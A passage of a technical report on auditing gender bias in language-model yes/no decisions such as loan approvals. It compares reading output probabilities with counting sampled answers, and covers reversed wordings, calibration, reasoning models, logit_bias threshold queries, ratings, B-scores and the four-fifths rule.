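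Balancing counts works less well when the wording effect is very strong. In the earlier example with log-odds of 0 and 0.2, a preference of 3 for "yes" gives approval rates of 95.3% and 96.1% on the approval question, and 4.7% and 5.7% on the rejection question. The averages are 50.0% and 50.9%, so the gap is 0.9 points instead of the 5.0 points it would be without the preference. Converting each share to log-odds before averaging would restore the gap of 0.2, but shares so close to 0% and 100% take thousands of answers to measure well enough.

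Averaging the two versions of a question also cancels a wording effect that differs between groups. In the example with shifts of 0.5 and 0.8, the woman is ahead by 0.3 on the approval question and behind by 0.3 on the rejection question, so the average is zero. Half the difference between the two gaps, 0.3, is how much the wording effect differs between the groups. The effect cancels only if each shift is equally strong in both versions, and Huang's result for Luna shows that how a question is reversed can matter. An auditor who has time should try a second way of reversing some of the questions.

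The balanced average describes the model's preference between applicants, but a bank usually uses only one wording. If women get fewer approvals under that wording, they lose loans even if another wording would have favoured them. The report should give the gap for the bank's exact prompt alongside the balanced average. If the gap appears only with that prompt, rewording it may be enough to fix the problem.

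### Correcting from output probabilities

If an API returns logprobs, an auditor can also estimate a constant wording effect and subtract it. In RBCorr, Bhatt and Ivanova do this with a calibration set in which "yes" is the right answer to half the questions. A model with no preference for either word should give both answers the same average logprob over such a set, so they subtract each answer's average from its logprob. A calibration set of 100 questions was generally enough for a stable result.

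Suppose the calibration averages are −1.2 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no". The model favours "no" by 0.8, so the correction adds 0.8 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. For an applicant whose log-odds were −0.5, the corrected value is 0.3, and the top answer changes from "no" to "yes".

The man and the woman get the same correction, so the log-odds gap between them does not change. RBCorr can help with gaps in percentage points and with top answers, but it cannot remove a wording effect that differs between groups. Calibrating each group separately would subtract any real bias along with the wording effect.

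The method also needs questions with known answers. For loans, these could be equal numbers of applications that plainly meet and plainly fail the bank's written criteria.

Corrections rarely carry over to a new setting. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 10% of transfers to another model succeeded, along with 10% of those to another prompt format and 22% of those to another set of questions. A bank that changes its model or its prompt would need to calibrate again.

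RBCorr requires output probabilities, and Bhatt and Ivanova tested it only on open-weight models. For closed models, they suggest estimating the preference for "yes" or "no" by sampling answers at a high temperature, but warn that this may be less precise. Several current APIs no longer allow users to change the temperature. At the default setting, a model that strongly prefers one word may still approve every clearly good application and refuse every clearly bad one, so counting its answers would not reveal the preference. Reversed questions are the better choice for these models because they need neither known answers nor output probabilities and can include the borderline applications where wording matters most.

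## How closely probabilities and answers agree

If a model answers without reasoning first, the share of "yes" answers sampled at temperature 1 estimates its output probability for "yes". The two measures can disagree when the auditor counts only the most likely answer to each question, when the written reply does not begin with the answer, or when the model reasons first. Studies that took both measures on the same models mostly found that the models favoured the same group on both, but often by different amounts. Rankings of models by bias are the least dependable, although most of the evidence for this comes from changes in question format.

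### Six decision models on the 70 decisions

In October 2026, Havinga made the comparison closest to a bank's situation. It covers six decision models, which developers build to choose between fixed options inside other software. A decision model returns a probability for each option in one step, without writing any text, and the software acts on the option with the highest probability. TypeSafe AI's Jev is closed, and the other five are open-weight. Havinga gave each model all 9,450 prompts from Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decisions and asked whether the answer to the question at the end of each prompt was yes.

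The gaps below are in log-odds, and positive values favour the woman or the non-binary person over the man. The last column shows which way the top answers changed when a woman replaced the man.

| Model | Developer | Woman minus man | Non-binary person minus man | Changed top answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | TypeSafe AI | 0.050 | 0.046 | mostly favour the woman |
| pplx-decider | Perplexity | 0.080 | 0.210 | go both ways |
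| clef-flash | Cloudflare | 0.097 | 0.145 | mostly favour the woman |
| granite-switch | IBM | 0.082 | 0.126 | mostly favour the woman |
| Kev | Jared Palmer | 0.058 | 0.060 | mostly favour the woman |
| d1 | Liquid AI | 0.018 | 0.024 | more often favour the man |

All the gaps are small, and all except d1's are statistically significant. Being a woman raised the average probability of "yes" most in clef-flash, by 1.5 percentage points. If a model with the same probabilities returned only sampled answers, the expected gap would still be 1.5 points. To detect it, an auditor would need about 6,000 answers per group if P(yes) were near 0.9 and about 17,000 if it were near 0.5, by the formula for two groups given earlier.

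Replacing the man with a woman changed the top answer in 34 to 110 of the 3,150 matched pairs (about 1% to 3.5%), depending on the model. In four models, most of these changes favoured the same group as the log-odds. The disagreement in d1 means little, because its log-odds gap could be due to chance. The result for pplx-decider is more worrying for an auditor who has only top answers, because its log-odds clearly favoured women but its changed answers had no clear direction. This is probably because the few pairs with probabilities near 50% did not lean the same way as the rest.

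Jev's counts also include noise from the service. When Havinga sent all 9,450 requests a second time, the top answer changed in 135 of them, or 1.4%. The man's and the woman's versions of a question are two separate calls, so about 45 of Jev's 3,150 pairs would differ even if gender had no effect. However, noise should favour men and women equally often, and most of Jev's changes between the two versions favoured women. The direction of these changes is therefore better evidence of bias than their number. The open-weight models repeated their answers exactly when Havinga sent them one request at a time.

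### When top answers enlarge a gap

Top answers exaggerate a lean when it is small but consistent. Havinga showed the models a child's sentence, such as one about learning about volcanoes in class, and asked who had written it, with "female", "male" and "non-binary" as the options. For the eight sentences that contained no hint of gender, clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but 89% of its top answers that named either one were "girl". Nearly every question had a small lean in the same direction, so nearly every top answer matched it. On BBQ's ambiguous gender questions, pplx-decider gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 0.65, and 81% of its committed answers named that person.

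In a third test, six models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to insult, harass, abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a disaster such as a nuclear apocalypse. All six rated these acts as more acceptable against a man. For harassment, Jev's gap between the ratings for a man and a woman was 1.69 points when Havinga weighted each rating by its probability, and 4.5 points when he counted only the most probable ratings.

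Top ratings also missed some gaps. Havinga compared 120 combinations of model, act and disaster. The averaged ratings showed a gap in the same direction in all of them, while the top ratings showed that gap in 85 and no gap in the other 35.

A zero gap in top answers is weak evidence that a model has no preference, because its probabilities can still contain a small but informative one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of texts from 1 to 9 and compared the scores with human preferences. GPT-4o's top scores were tied for 17% of the pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B's for 35%. The probability-weighted average scores agreed with the human choice in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's, where guessing would give 50%.

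Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, compared token probabilities with generated choices in six open-weight models. Their prompts described a person with a physical attribute, such as long hair, and they recorded whether the model used "he", "she" or "they". For each prompt, they read the probabilities once and generated ten replies. They then mentioned gender in the prompts or added an instruction, and measured how much the pronoun shares changed. The two measures showed the same pattern across three types of task, but the shifts were larger in the generated replies. Gao and Kreiss attribute this to small changes in probability that switch the model from one pronoun to another.

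Sampling noise probably explains part of the difference. If a model splits evenly between two pronouns, the share of each pronoun will differ by about 18 percentage points on average between two sets of ten replies to the same prompt. The study's measure ignores direction, so these differences add up instead of cancelling. The study also used each model's default settings, and a temperature below 1 would enlarge shifts near 50%. Its results support the conclusion that probabilities and generated answers shift in the same direction more firmly than any estimate of how much the answers exaggerate those shifts. It measured the effect of rewording prompts, which may not behave like a gap between groups.

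A small change to a model can flip top answers near the threshold, which makes comparisons of single questions unreliable. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score did not change significantly. Uncertain answers changed 10% to 20% of the time, compared with usually less than 2% for confident ones.

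An auditor who measures both probabilities and answers should therefore expect them to disagree on some questions, especially if the probabilities come from a compressed copy of the model. The comparison also needs a separate result for each group, because Hua and colleagues found that compression could make bias up to 18.6% worse for some groups and 14.1% better for others while the overall score stayed about the same.

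### Confidence filters and "can't tell"

Some developers advise customers to act only on confident answers. Havinga tested this with a confidence score that TypeSafe defines as

confidence = (k × p − 1) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of options and p is the probability of the top answer. The score is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. TypeSafe's example threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 75% with two options and 67% with three.

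The filter would have caught almost every change due to gender in the 70 decisions, but the results were worse on 570 ambiguous BBQ questions about gender.

| Model | Committed answers | Stereotyped share | Answers that pass the filter | Stereotyped share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0% | none | none | none |
| pplx-decider | 8% | 81% | 16 of 43 | 100% |
| Kev | 13% | 59% | none | none |
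| d1 | 22% | 72% | 30 of 124 | 67% |
| clef-flash | 33% | 76% | 79 of 190 | 85% |
| granite-switch | 61% | 76% | 212 of 347 | 85% |

The filter reduced the number of stereotyped answers in every model that gave any, but in three models it removed a larger share of the other committed answers. For granite-switch, about 264 of the 347 committed answers were stereotyped and 83 were not. About 180 of the stereotyped answers and 32 of the others passed the filter, so it removed roughly a third of the stereotyped answers and three fifths of the rest. An auditor who looked only at the filtered answers would see fewer errors but a stronger lean toward stereotypes. If a bank uses such a filter, the audit should report the results before and after filtering, and what happens to applicants when the filter rejects the model's answer about them.

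Offering "can't tell" had a larger effect on the sentences with no hint of gender. When the models had to choose a gender, clef-flash answered "girl" 85% of the time and granite-switch 82%. With "can't tell" as a fourth option, clef-flash, Jev, Kev and d1 chose it every time. The other two, pplx-decider and granite-switch, chose it 92% and 79% of the time. Counting clef-flash's answers would show a strong lean toward "girl" in the first test and none in the second, although the sentences were the same.

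The second result doesn't show that these models always abstain for good reasons. Kev, d1 and Jev also chose "can't tell" for 65% to 75% of the sentences with stereotypically feminine content. Havinga wrote the eight neutral sentences and didn't have human raters check them, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the change.

The interface can matter as much as the options. IBM's granite-switch has one interface for decisions and another for ordinary text. On the ambiguous BBQ gender questions, it picked a person 61% of the time through the decision interface and 9% through the text interface. The stereotyped share of those answers was 76% for decisions and 42% for text, although the text figure rests on only about 50 answers. Havinga used the top answer in both cases, so the difference did not come from how answers were counted. IBM describes a separate set of weights that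 switches on for decisions, so the two interfaces may not run the same computation. If a bank uses the decision interface, an audit of the text interface could miss most of the stereotyped answers.

### Rankings that change with the task

The form of the question can change which of several models appears least biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put 360 of BBQ's gender questions to three open-weight models in three formats. The models chose from a list, rated their agreement with a statement or replied freely. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three when it chose from a list and the least biased when it replied freely.

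Much of the difference arose because the models more often avoided naming either person in free replies, which lowers BBQ's bias score. A fourth model sorted those replies and counted refusals, vague answers and irrelevant ones as "unknown", so part of the apparent improvement may come from the sorting. Averaging the ratings also hid bias on ambiguous questions. Many ratings showed strong agreement with a stereotype and many showed strong disagreement, so the average was near zero.

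The study counted ten answers to each question in all three formats and did not use output probabilities, so it shows that a ranking can reverse even when the type of measure stays the same. If an auditor compares a published probability score from multiple-choice questions with yes-or-no counts from a new audit, the change in format alone could explain a disagreement between them.

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) found a similar problem when it compared models' answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions with free text they wrote about ambiguous situations. Across models, the bias scores from the two tasks had no detectable relationship in English and a slightly negative one in Korean, so a low BBQ score did not predict less biased writing.

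Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared two measures of bias using the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. The first compared the probability a model gave to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it gave to a version about another group. The second used textual entailment, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "James is a danger to children" follows from "James is queer". The highest R² between the two kinds of score was 0.328, so one explained at most about a third of the variation in the other.

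The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. One version of BERT, an early language model, was trained further on news articles to reduce its bias. Its score on token probabilities improved from 70.7 to 58.5, where 50 is ideal, but its score on entailment worsened from 63.2 to 79.5.

This is weak evidence about yes-or-no audits of current models. Felkner and colleagues tested only BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and they had to retrain each model before it could judge entailment, so the two scores did not come from the same weights. Their eight ways of scoring entailment also agreed poorly with one another. Most of those scores compared probabilities too, so the study is better evidence about the effect of changing the task than about the effect of replacing probabilities with counts.

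Rankings of questions within one model are steadier. Havinga had the six decision models judge 18 moral items both with a rating and with "yes" or "no". The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. But the gap between groups is a small difference between two such judgements and can change even when the items stay in much the same order.

### First tokens and written answers

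Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that the most probable option letter at the first token often differed from the answer the model went on to write. Both papers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models, and classified the full written reply to identify the model's answer.

| Model | Mismatch between first token and written answer |
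|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% |

Many of these mismatches arose because the reply did not start with an answer. A model that opens with "Sure" still gives some probability to A, B, C and D as the first token, even though it isn't choosing an answer at that point. Gemma usually started with "Answer:", but *Look at the Text* found that reading a later token made Gemma's results only slightly more consistent. On MMLU, Gemma's first-token choices were correct 30.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for its written answers.

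Refusals contributed to the mismatch on opinion questions, which *My Answer is C* measured at up to 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. An example in the prompt could also distort the first token. When the example reply was "C", Llama 2 70B's first token pointed to "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

These models are old, and their figures should not be applied to current ones. The mismatch was already much lower in the larger models. Results from newer studies are more mixed. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) had ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict people's answers to political surveys, and checked whether each model's answers stayed the same when the options were reversed or their text was replaced with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the largest models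 scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they had to write one of the valid options.

Adding the words "My answer is" before the token raised the first score only to 0.32. Limiting the first token to valid options raised it to 0.53, still well below the score for written answers. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. Their results show that first-token readings were still unstable in models after Llama 2. However, they did not measure how often the two answers differed for the same question, and predicting a voter's choice is a different task from judging a loan.

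Havinga tests this more directly on a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, by comparing the probabilities of option letters with five generated answers per request to the same questions. The gaps are in rating points, and a positive gap means the model rated harm to a man as more acceptable. The first three gaps are for acts that would prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and the fourth is from a longer story about a bomb.

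| Test | Option letters | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment gap | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| Abuse gap | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| Torture gap | 1.50 | 0.59 |
| Gap in the story | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| "Girl" for sentences with no hint of gender | 42% | 44% |

Both methods found a gap in the same direction for every act, but torture had the largest of the three gaps with option letters and the smallest with generated answers. The last two rows match closely. These results cover one model and a few moral questions, so they don't establish how well the measures agree on loans or jobs. They do suggest that, in a recent model, probabilities indicate the direction of a bias more reliably than where it is largest.

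In a new audit, the earlier check on the total probability of "yes" and "no" will also catch replies that do not start with an answer. A high total for the man's version of a question and a low total for the woman's would create a false gap between them. The auditor should also collect complete replies to a sample of questions from each group and compare them with the probability readings.

### What a single reading means in a reasoning model

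A reasoning model's overall probability of "yes" is an average over all the chains of reasoning it might write. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) defines it this way, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from the probability the same model gives when it answers without thinking. Measuring the probability with reasoning off therefore gives a different quantity. So does measuring it at the final word, because by then the chain of reasoning has usually settled the answer.

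Several studies outside bias audits found that output probabilities can become more concentrated when a model reasons before answering. In the judging study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, asking GPT-4o to explain itself first reduced the typical spread of its scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that handles images and text reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation. Its first answer still had some uncertainty, but after one round, the probability of its next answer was close to 1. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that final-answer probabilities can saturate heavily after long reasoning.

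The value of a final-word probability depends on how much it varies between chains. Let q be the probability of "yes" after one particular chain, and let p be the average of q over all chains. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

The left side is the variance of a single counted answer, and the variance of q is the variance of a single probability reading. Without reasoning, q always equals p, so its variance is zero and one reading is enough. Suppose instead that 88% of reasoning chains end with q at 0.99 and 12% with q at 0.01. Then p is 0.872, a counted answer has a variance of 0.111 and a probability reading has a variance of 0.101. A hundred readings would estimate p only about as precisely as 110 counted answers.

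Auditors who do have final-word probabilities should average them across calls before converting to log-odds, because converting first mostly measures how certain the model becomes by the end of its reasoning. Suppose 88% of the man's chains and 82% of the woman's favour approval, and q, the final-word probability of approval, is again either 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging first gives a log-odds gap of 0.45, while converting first gives 0.55. If the readings were 0.9999 and 0.0001 instead, averaging first would give 0.48 and converting first would give 1.11, even though the applicants' chances had barely changed.

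*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* avoids some of the saturation by interrupting the reasoning when it is 95% complete and asking for an answer. This may help to measure confidence in that answer, but the measurement still depends on the one chain of reasoning before it. An auditor would have to repeat it over many chains to estimate p, and the interruption could change the result. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction for the confidence that models state in words. Confidence stated before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards estimates how likely one particular answer is to be correct.

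No published study appears to have measured bias from the same group swap in a reasoning model using both final-word probabilities and repeated complete answers. Ahnert and colleagues come closest by reading token probabilities after Qwen 3 had finished reasoning. They found that these methods produced more invalid answers, especially for reasoning models, but they studied surveys and did not compare gaps between groups.

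The main argument for counting a reasoning model's answers is therefore the arithmetic, which holds for any model as long as the calls are independent. An auditor who has both counts and probabilities should use the counts as the reference for checking the probabilities.

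## Getting finer readings when probabilities are hidden

An auditor who can't read the probability of "yes" can sometimes find out whether it is above or below a chosen value. Some APIs have a setting called logit_bias, which adds a constant to the logit of any token the customer names. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the constant can range from −100 to 100, and the software adds it before picking a token.

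With a and b as the logits of "yes" and "no", the probability p of "yes" reaches a threshold t when

a − b ≥ ln(t / (1 − t))

The auditor therefore adds −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the logit of "yes" and asks for the top answer. The reply is "yes" if p is at least t and "no" otherwise. In the first bakery example, p is 88.1% for the man and 81.8% for the woman, so the ordinary top answer is "yes" for both. For a threshold of 85%, the constant is −1.73. Adding it changes the log-odds to 0.27 for the man and −0.23 for the woman, so he still gets "yes" but she now gets "no".

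Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, using four small open-weight models whose true probabilities they could also read. They added 50 to the logits of both answers so that the model would not choose any other token, then added a further constant to one of them to set the threshold. In 4,000 queries, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, every reply was one of the two answers and was consistent with the true probability. They didn't test a closed API, which may not apply the setting as documented.

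The method needs a temperature of 0 and a model that answers with its first token. It also compares only two single tokens, so it ignores "Yes" if the auditor has boosted only "yes". Plaud and colleagues used the letters A and B and randomly assigned their meanings for each question. The random assignment mattered because swapping the letters changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points in Mistral 7B and 4 in Gemma 2 9B.

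### What ten calls can buy

How much an auditor learns from a threshold query depends on the threshold they choose. If the threshold is a random number between 0 and 1, the reply is "yes" with probability p, just as a sampled answer would be. The table compares four ways to use ten calls on a question where p is 0.5.

| Ten calls | Precision |
|---|---|
| Sampled answers | standard error of 0.16 |
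| Random thresholds, counting "yes" | standard error of 0.16 |
| Random thresholds, keeping a record of each | a range about 0.18 wide on average |
| Successive halvings | a range 0.001 wide |

Successive halving starts with a threshold of 0.5, then tries 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the reply, and so on. Each call halves the range that can contain p, so ten calls narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. Estimating p from sampled answers would take about 250,000 calls to reach a standard error of 0.001.

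For a bias audit, halving the range of log-odds works better than halving the range of probabilities. After ten halvings of the probability range, 0.9991 and 0.9999 fall in the same slice, although they differ by 2.2 in log-odds. Plaud and colleagues searched log-odds from −15 to 15, which covered every value in their experiments, and ten halvings cut that range to a width of 0.03. For the bakery applicants, twenty calls in total would place the gap in log-odds between 0.47 and 0.53. Counting would take about 500 answers for each applicant just to detect the gap.

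The saving is similar for a whole audit. In the earlier example with 70 questions, ten sampled answers per version took 1,400 calls and gave a standard error of 2.7 points. The same 1,400 calls, used for halvings, would remove nearly all the sampling noise and leave only the variation between questions, for a standard error of about 0.6 points.

A service whose logits vary slightly from call to call will sometimes give the wrong reply, but only when the threshold is close to the true value. The final error is therefore about as large as the variation. Repeating the whole search on a few questions will show the size of this error.

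If the question offers "unsure" as an answer, one search compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a second compares those of "unsure" and "no". Together, the searches give all three probabilities, as long as the model assigns almost no probability to other tokens.

### One call per question

Ten calls for each of several thousand questions may cost too much, and Plaud and colleagues designed their method for an auditor who makes only one call per question. It estimates an average score over all the questions but doesn't recover the probability for any single one, and it needs questions with known answers.

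One such score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of "yes" and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if "yes" was right and 0 if "no" was. Lower is better. For each question the auditor draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, makes one query and records

- 2(1 − t) if the right answer was "yes" and the reply was "no"
- 2t if the right answer was "no" and the reply was "yes"
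- 0 if the reply was right.

Suppose that "yes" is right and p is 0.8. The auditor then records 2(1 − t) when the threshold t is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 0.04, which is (1 − 0.8)². For any p, the average is (1 − p)², so the estimate is unbiased. The random thresholds add variance, but Plaud and colleagues prove that they add at most 1/(3N) with N questions. For 1,000 questions, the added variance alone would give a standard error of at most 0.018.

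A group swap has no right answers, so the Brier score cannot measure the bias this report is about. A bank with records of past loans could use the score to check whether the model predicts repayment as well for women as for men. For a group swap, halving on a modest number of questions is a better use of the setting.

### When the temperature is fixed

The same setting can also help with a saturated question when the temperature is not 0. Adding a constant c to the logit of "yes" adds c to its log-odds, and sampled answers follow the new probability. As shown earlier, telling a 99.8% chance of "yes" from a 99.9% chance takes about 23,500 answers per group. A constant of −6.56 changes these chances to 41% and 59%, so about 130 answers per group are enough. If the model samples at a temperature of 1, subtracting c from the log-odds of each observed share recovers the original log-odds.

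An auditor without such a setting can weaken the application in steps, as described earlier, until the model answers "yes" for the man about half the time.

### Which models accept logit_bias

Very few current closed models both accept the setting and hide their probabilities.

| Model | logit_bias | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | accepted, but may have no effect | yes |
| GPT-5 chat (gpt-5-chat-latest) | accepted | no |
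| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | probably not | no |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | unconfirmed | apparently, with reasoning off |
| Claude models | ignored | no |
| Gemini models | missing in 2025 | only some older models |

OpenAI does not publish a list of the models that support logit_bias. Its help page on the setting refers only to "supported Chat Completions models", and the API reference warns that support can differ for newer reasoning models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 lists the settings developers should remove when a model reasons, and logit_bias isn't among them. This is only weak evidence that logit_bias works during reasoning, because Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed it in 2025 as unsupported on the reasoning models of the time.

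GPT-5 chat was the ideal case for threshold queries because it accepted logit_bias and temperature but would not return logprobs, according to a developer who tried each setting in turn and reported the results in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. OpenAI then announced that it would shut the model down on July 23, 2026. Models that return logprobs seldom need threshold queries. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported getting at least the logprob of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, although some requests for the logprobs of alternative tokens ended in a server error. When those requests fail, a threshold search could be a fallback if the model accepts logit_bias.

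Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's API run on Claude. The interface ignores logit_bias without returning an error, so a threshold script would collect answers unaffected by logit_bias unless the model rejected the script's temperature of 0. In the 2025 forum post *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a developer asked Google to add the setting to Gemini. Even if Google has since added it, Gemini 4 doesn't allow the temperature of 0 that the script uses.

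Before relying on the setting, an auditor should test it by banning the answer the model prefers and checking that the answer changes. In *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all*, a developer gave "Yes" +100 and "No" −100 on GPT-4o, asked whether a carrot is a fruit, and still got "No". Another developer replied that the setting had worked on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o a month earlier. Using the wrong token numbers would also leave the answer unchanged. Token numbers differ between models, and OpenAI notes that a leading space or a capital letter can change them.

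Even if a reasoning model supported logit bias, it may be of limited help. A constant large enough to force "yes" or "no" could disrupt the reasoning text if the software applied it there too. If the software applied it only to the answer, the query would measure the probability of "yes" after one particular chain of reasoning, which is usually already close to 0 or 1.

### Asking for a rating or a probability

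Any model can reply with a number, so the auditor can ask "How strong is this application, from 0 to 100?" or "What is the probability that this loan should be approved?" and compare the averages for the two groups. This can measure the gap more precisely than counting answers. If the model's ratings vary by 5 points from call to call, 100 calls per version give a standard error of 0.7 points for the gap, compared with about 5 for the counted answers about the bakery applicants.

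But the rating is also text the model generates, and it need not match the probability that the model answers "yes". A model could rate both applicants 85 and still approve the man 88% of the time and the woman 82%, so the ratings, though precise, would miss the gap.

Plaud and colleagues compared how well stated confidence and other readings estimate calibration error on true-or-false questions. Calibration error is how far a model's probabilities depart from how often it is right. In three of eight combinations of model and question set, the estimate from stated confidence was typically off by more than the calibration error itself. The worst was Llama 3.1 8B on questions from MMLU, where the calibration error was 0.060 and the estimate was typically off by 0.404. Estimates from four sampled answers per question were more accurate than those from stated confidence in all eight combinations.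 Llama and Mistral gave no readable number in roughly 5% to 7% of replies.

These are small models from 2024, and the test may be too strict for a group swap. If a model overstates its confidence by ten points for everybody, it is poorly calibrated, but the gap between the man and the woman stays the same. An auditor needs to know whether the model's stated confidence changes when its answers change.

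The evidence on that question is mixed. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to pick at random from four options. The models often chose one option more than half the time, and their stated confidence did not track how uneven their choices were. Havinga's results, described in the previous section, are more encouraging because ratings and yes-or-no answers ranked moral items in much the same order. Lu and colleagues found that the two formats can still differ in level, so a rating above the midpoint is not the same as a "yes".

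Ratings are therefore most useful for choosing which questions to ask the model more times. An auditor could cheaply collect ratings for every question, then count answers on those with the largest rating gaps, plus a random selection of the rest to see what the ratings missed. The rating should come from a separate chat, because a model that has just rated an application 85 may then approve it to stay consistent. If the bank's own software asks for a score and applies a cut-off, the rating determines the decision, so the auditor should measure the rating directly.

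### Separate chats against one chat

Counts normally come from separate chats, in which the model can't see its earlier answers. Vo and colleagues also asked the same question 30 times within one chat, and defined

B-score = share of an answer in 30 separate chats − its share in one chat of 30 turns

GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time when asked for a random digit in separate chats. When asked repeatedly in one chat, it spread its choices almost evenly, so 7 came up about 10% of the time. The B-score for 7 is the first rate minus the second, or about 0.6. A negative score means that the model gives an answer less often in separate chats than when it can see its earlier answers.

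The study covered nine topics, including gender, race and politics, each with four kinds of question. The table shows the B-score of each model's favourite answer, averaged across the eight models. For easy and hard questions, the average includes only favourites that were wrong.

| Kind of question | Average B-score |
|---|---|
| Asks for a random choice | +0.41 |
| Asks for a preference | +0.27 |
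| Hard, with one right answer | +0.15 |
| Easy, with one right answer | +0.06 |

Vo and colleagues interpret a high score as a habit that the model can correct. They interpret a score near zero as a real preference if the model also chooses one answer much more often than the others. For example, GPT-4o kept choosing Biden over Trump in one chat when they asked for its own vote, but split its choices about evenly when they asked for a random one.

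Other explanations fit the same numbers. A request for a random choice encourages varied answers, so a model may avoid 7 simply because 7 appears in its last reply. A model may also repeat an earlier answer for consistency, which would bring the score close to zero even if the model had no real preference.

In an audit, the B-score suits questions with several equally good answers, such as which of two equally qualified applicants to interview. Suppose a model picks the man in 90% of separate chats. If it picks him 50% of the time when asked repeatedly within one chat, the B-score is +0.4, and the preference may be a default that a change of prompt could remove. If it picks him 90% of the time there too, the score is zero and the preference is probably harder to change. An employer asks about each pair only once, so in both cases the man gets 90% of the interviews. A B-score near zero is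 therefore not evidence of fairness, and the share from separate chats remains the measure of bias.

The method uses only the model's replies, so it works on any closed model that can hold a conversation. However, it can require a lot of processing. If the software resends the conversation at every turn, 30 turns process the question 465 times instead of 30. The scores are also noisy. If the true share of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 30 separate chats has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and any variation in the single chat adds to that. Because earlier replies in the single chat influence later ones, the auditor should treat the whole chat as one observation and run several. Vo and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times for each question.

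## Testing the answer measure before relying on it

If a bank's software approves a loan whenever the model answers "yes", the share of "yes" answers is the approval rate, so an auditor who counts answers is measuring the outcome directly. Havinga likewise recommends that audits read a model's output the way its application does.

If an auditor wants to find a weak preference that changes few answers, or to track small changes between versions of a model, answer counts are only a proxy. Suppose the auditor puts the same 70 questions to two versions, with 50 calls per question for each applicant, and about half the answers are "yes". Sampling noise alone would then produce a standard error of 1.7 points in the change in the gap between the applicants' "yes" rates. If an update widened that gap from 2 points to 4, the auditor would miss the change nearly four times in five.

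### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without a good reason. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Havinga, Zollo and colleagues, 2024) relates tests like Tamkin and colleagues' to both doctrines. A group swap is closer to a test of disparate treatment, because only the stated group changes. Disparate impact depends on how often real applicants from each group succeed, so testing for it means comparing selection rates.

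The best-known test is the four-fifths rule from federal hiring guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

The ratio depends on the starting rate as well as on the bias. The table uses the bakery example's log-odds gap of 0.5 for three applications.

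| Application | Man | Woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 88.1% | 81.8% | 0.93 |
| Borderline | 55.0% | 42.6% | 0.77 |
| Weak | 7.6% | 4.7% | 0.63 |

How the auditor treats unsure answers can also decide the result. In the earlier example with 60 and 45 "yes" answers out of 100, the ratio is 0.75, but it rises to 1 if the auditor drops the unsure answers. If the bank approves only on a "yes", the relevant ratio is 0.75.

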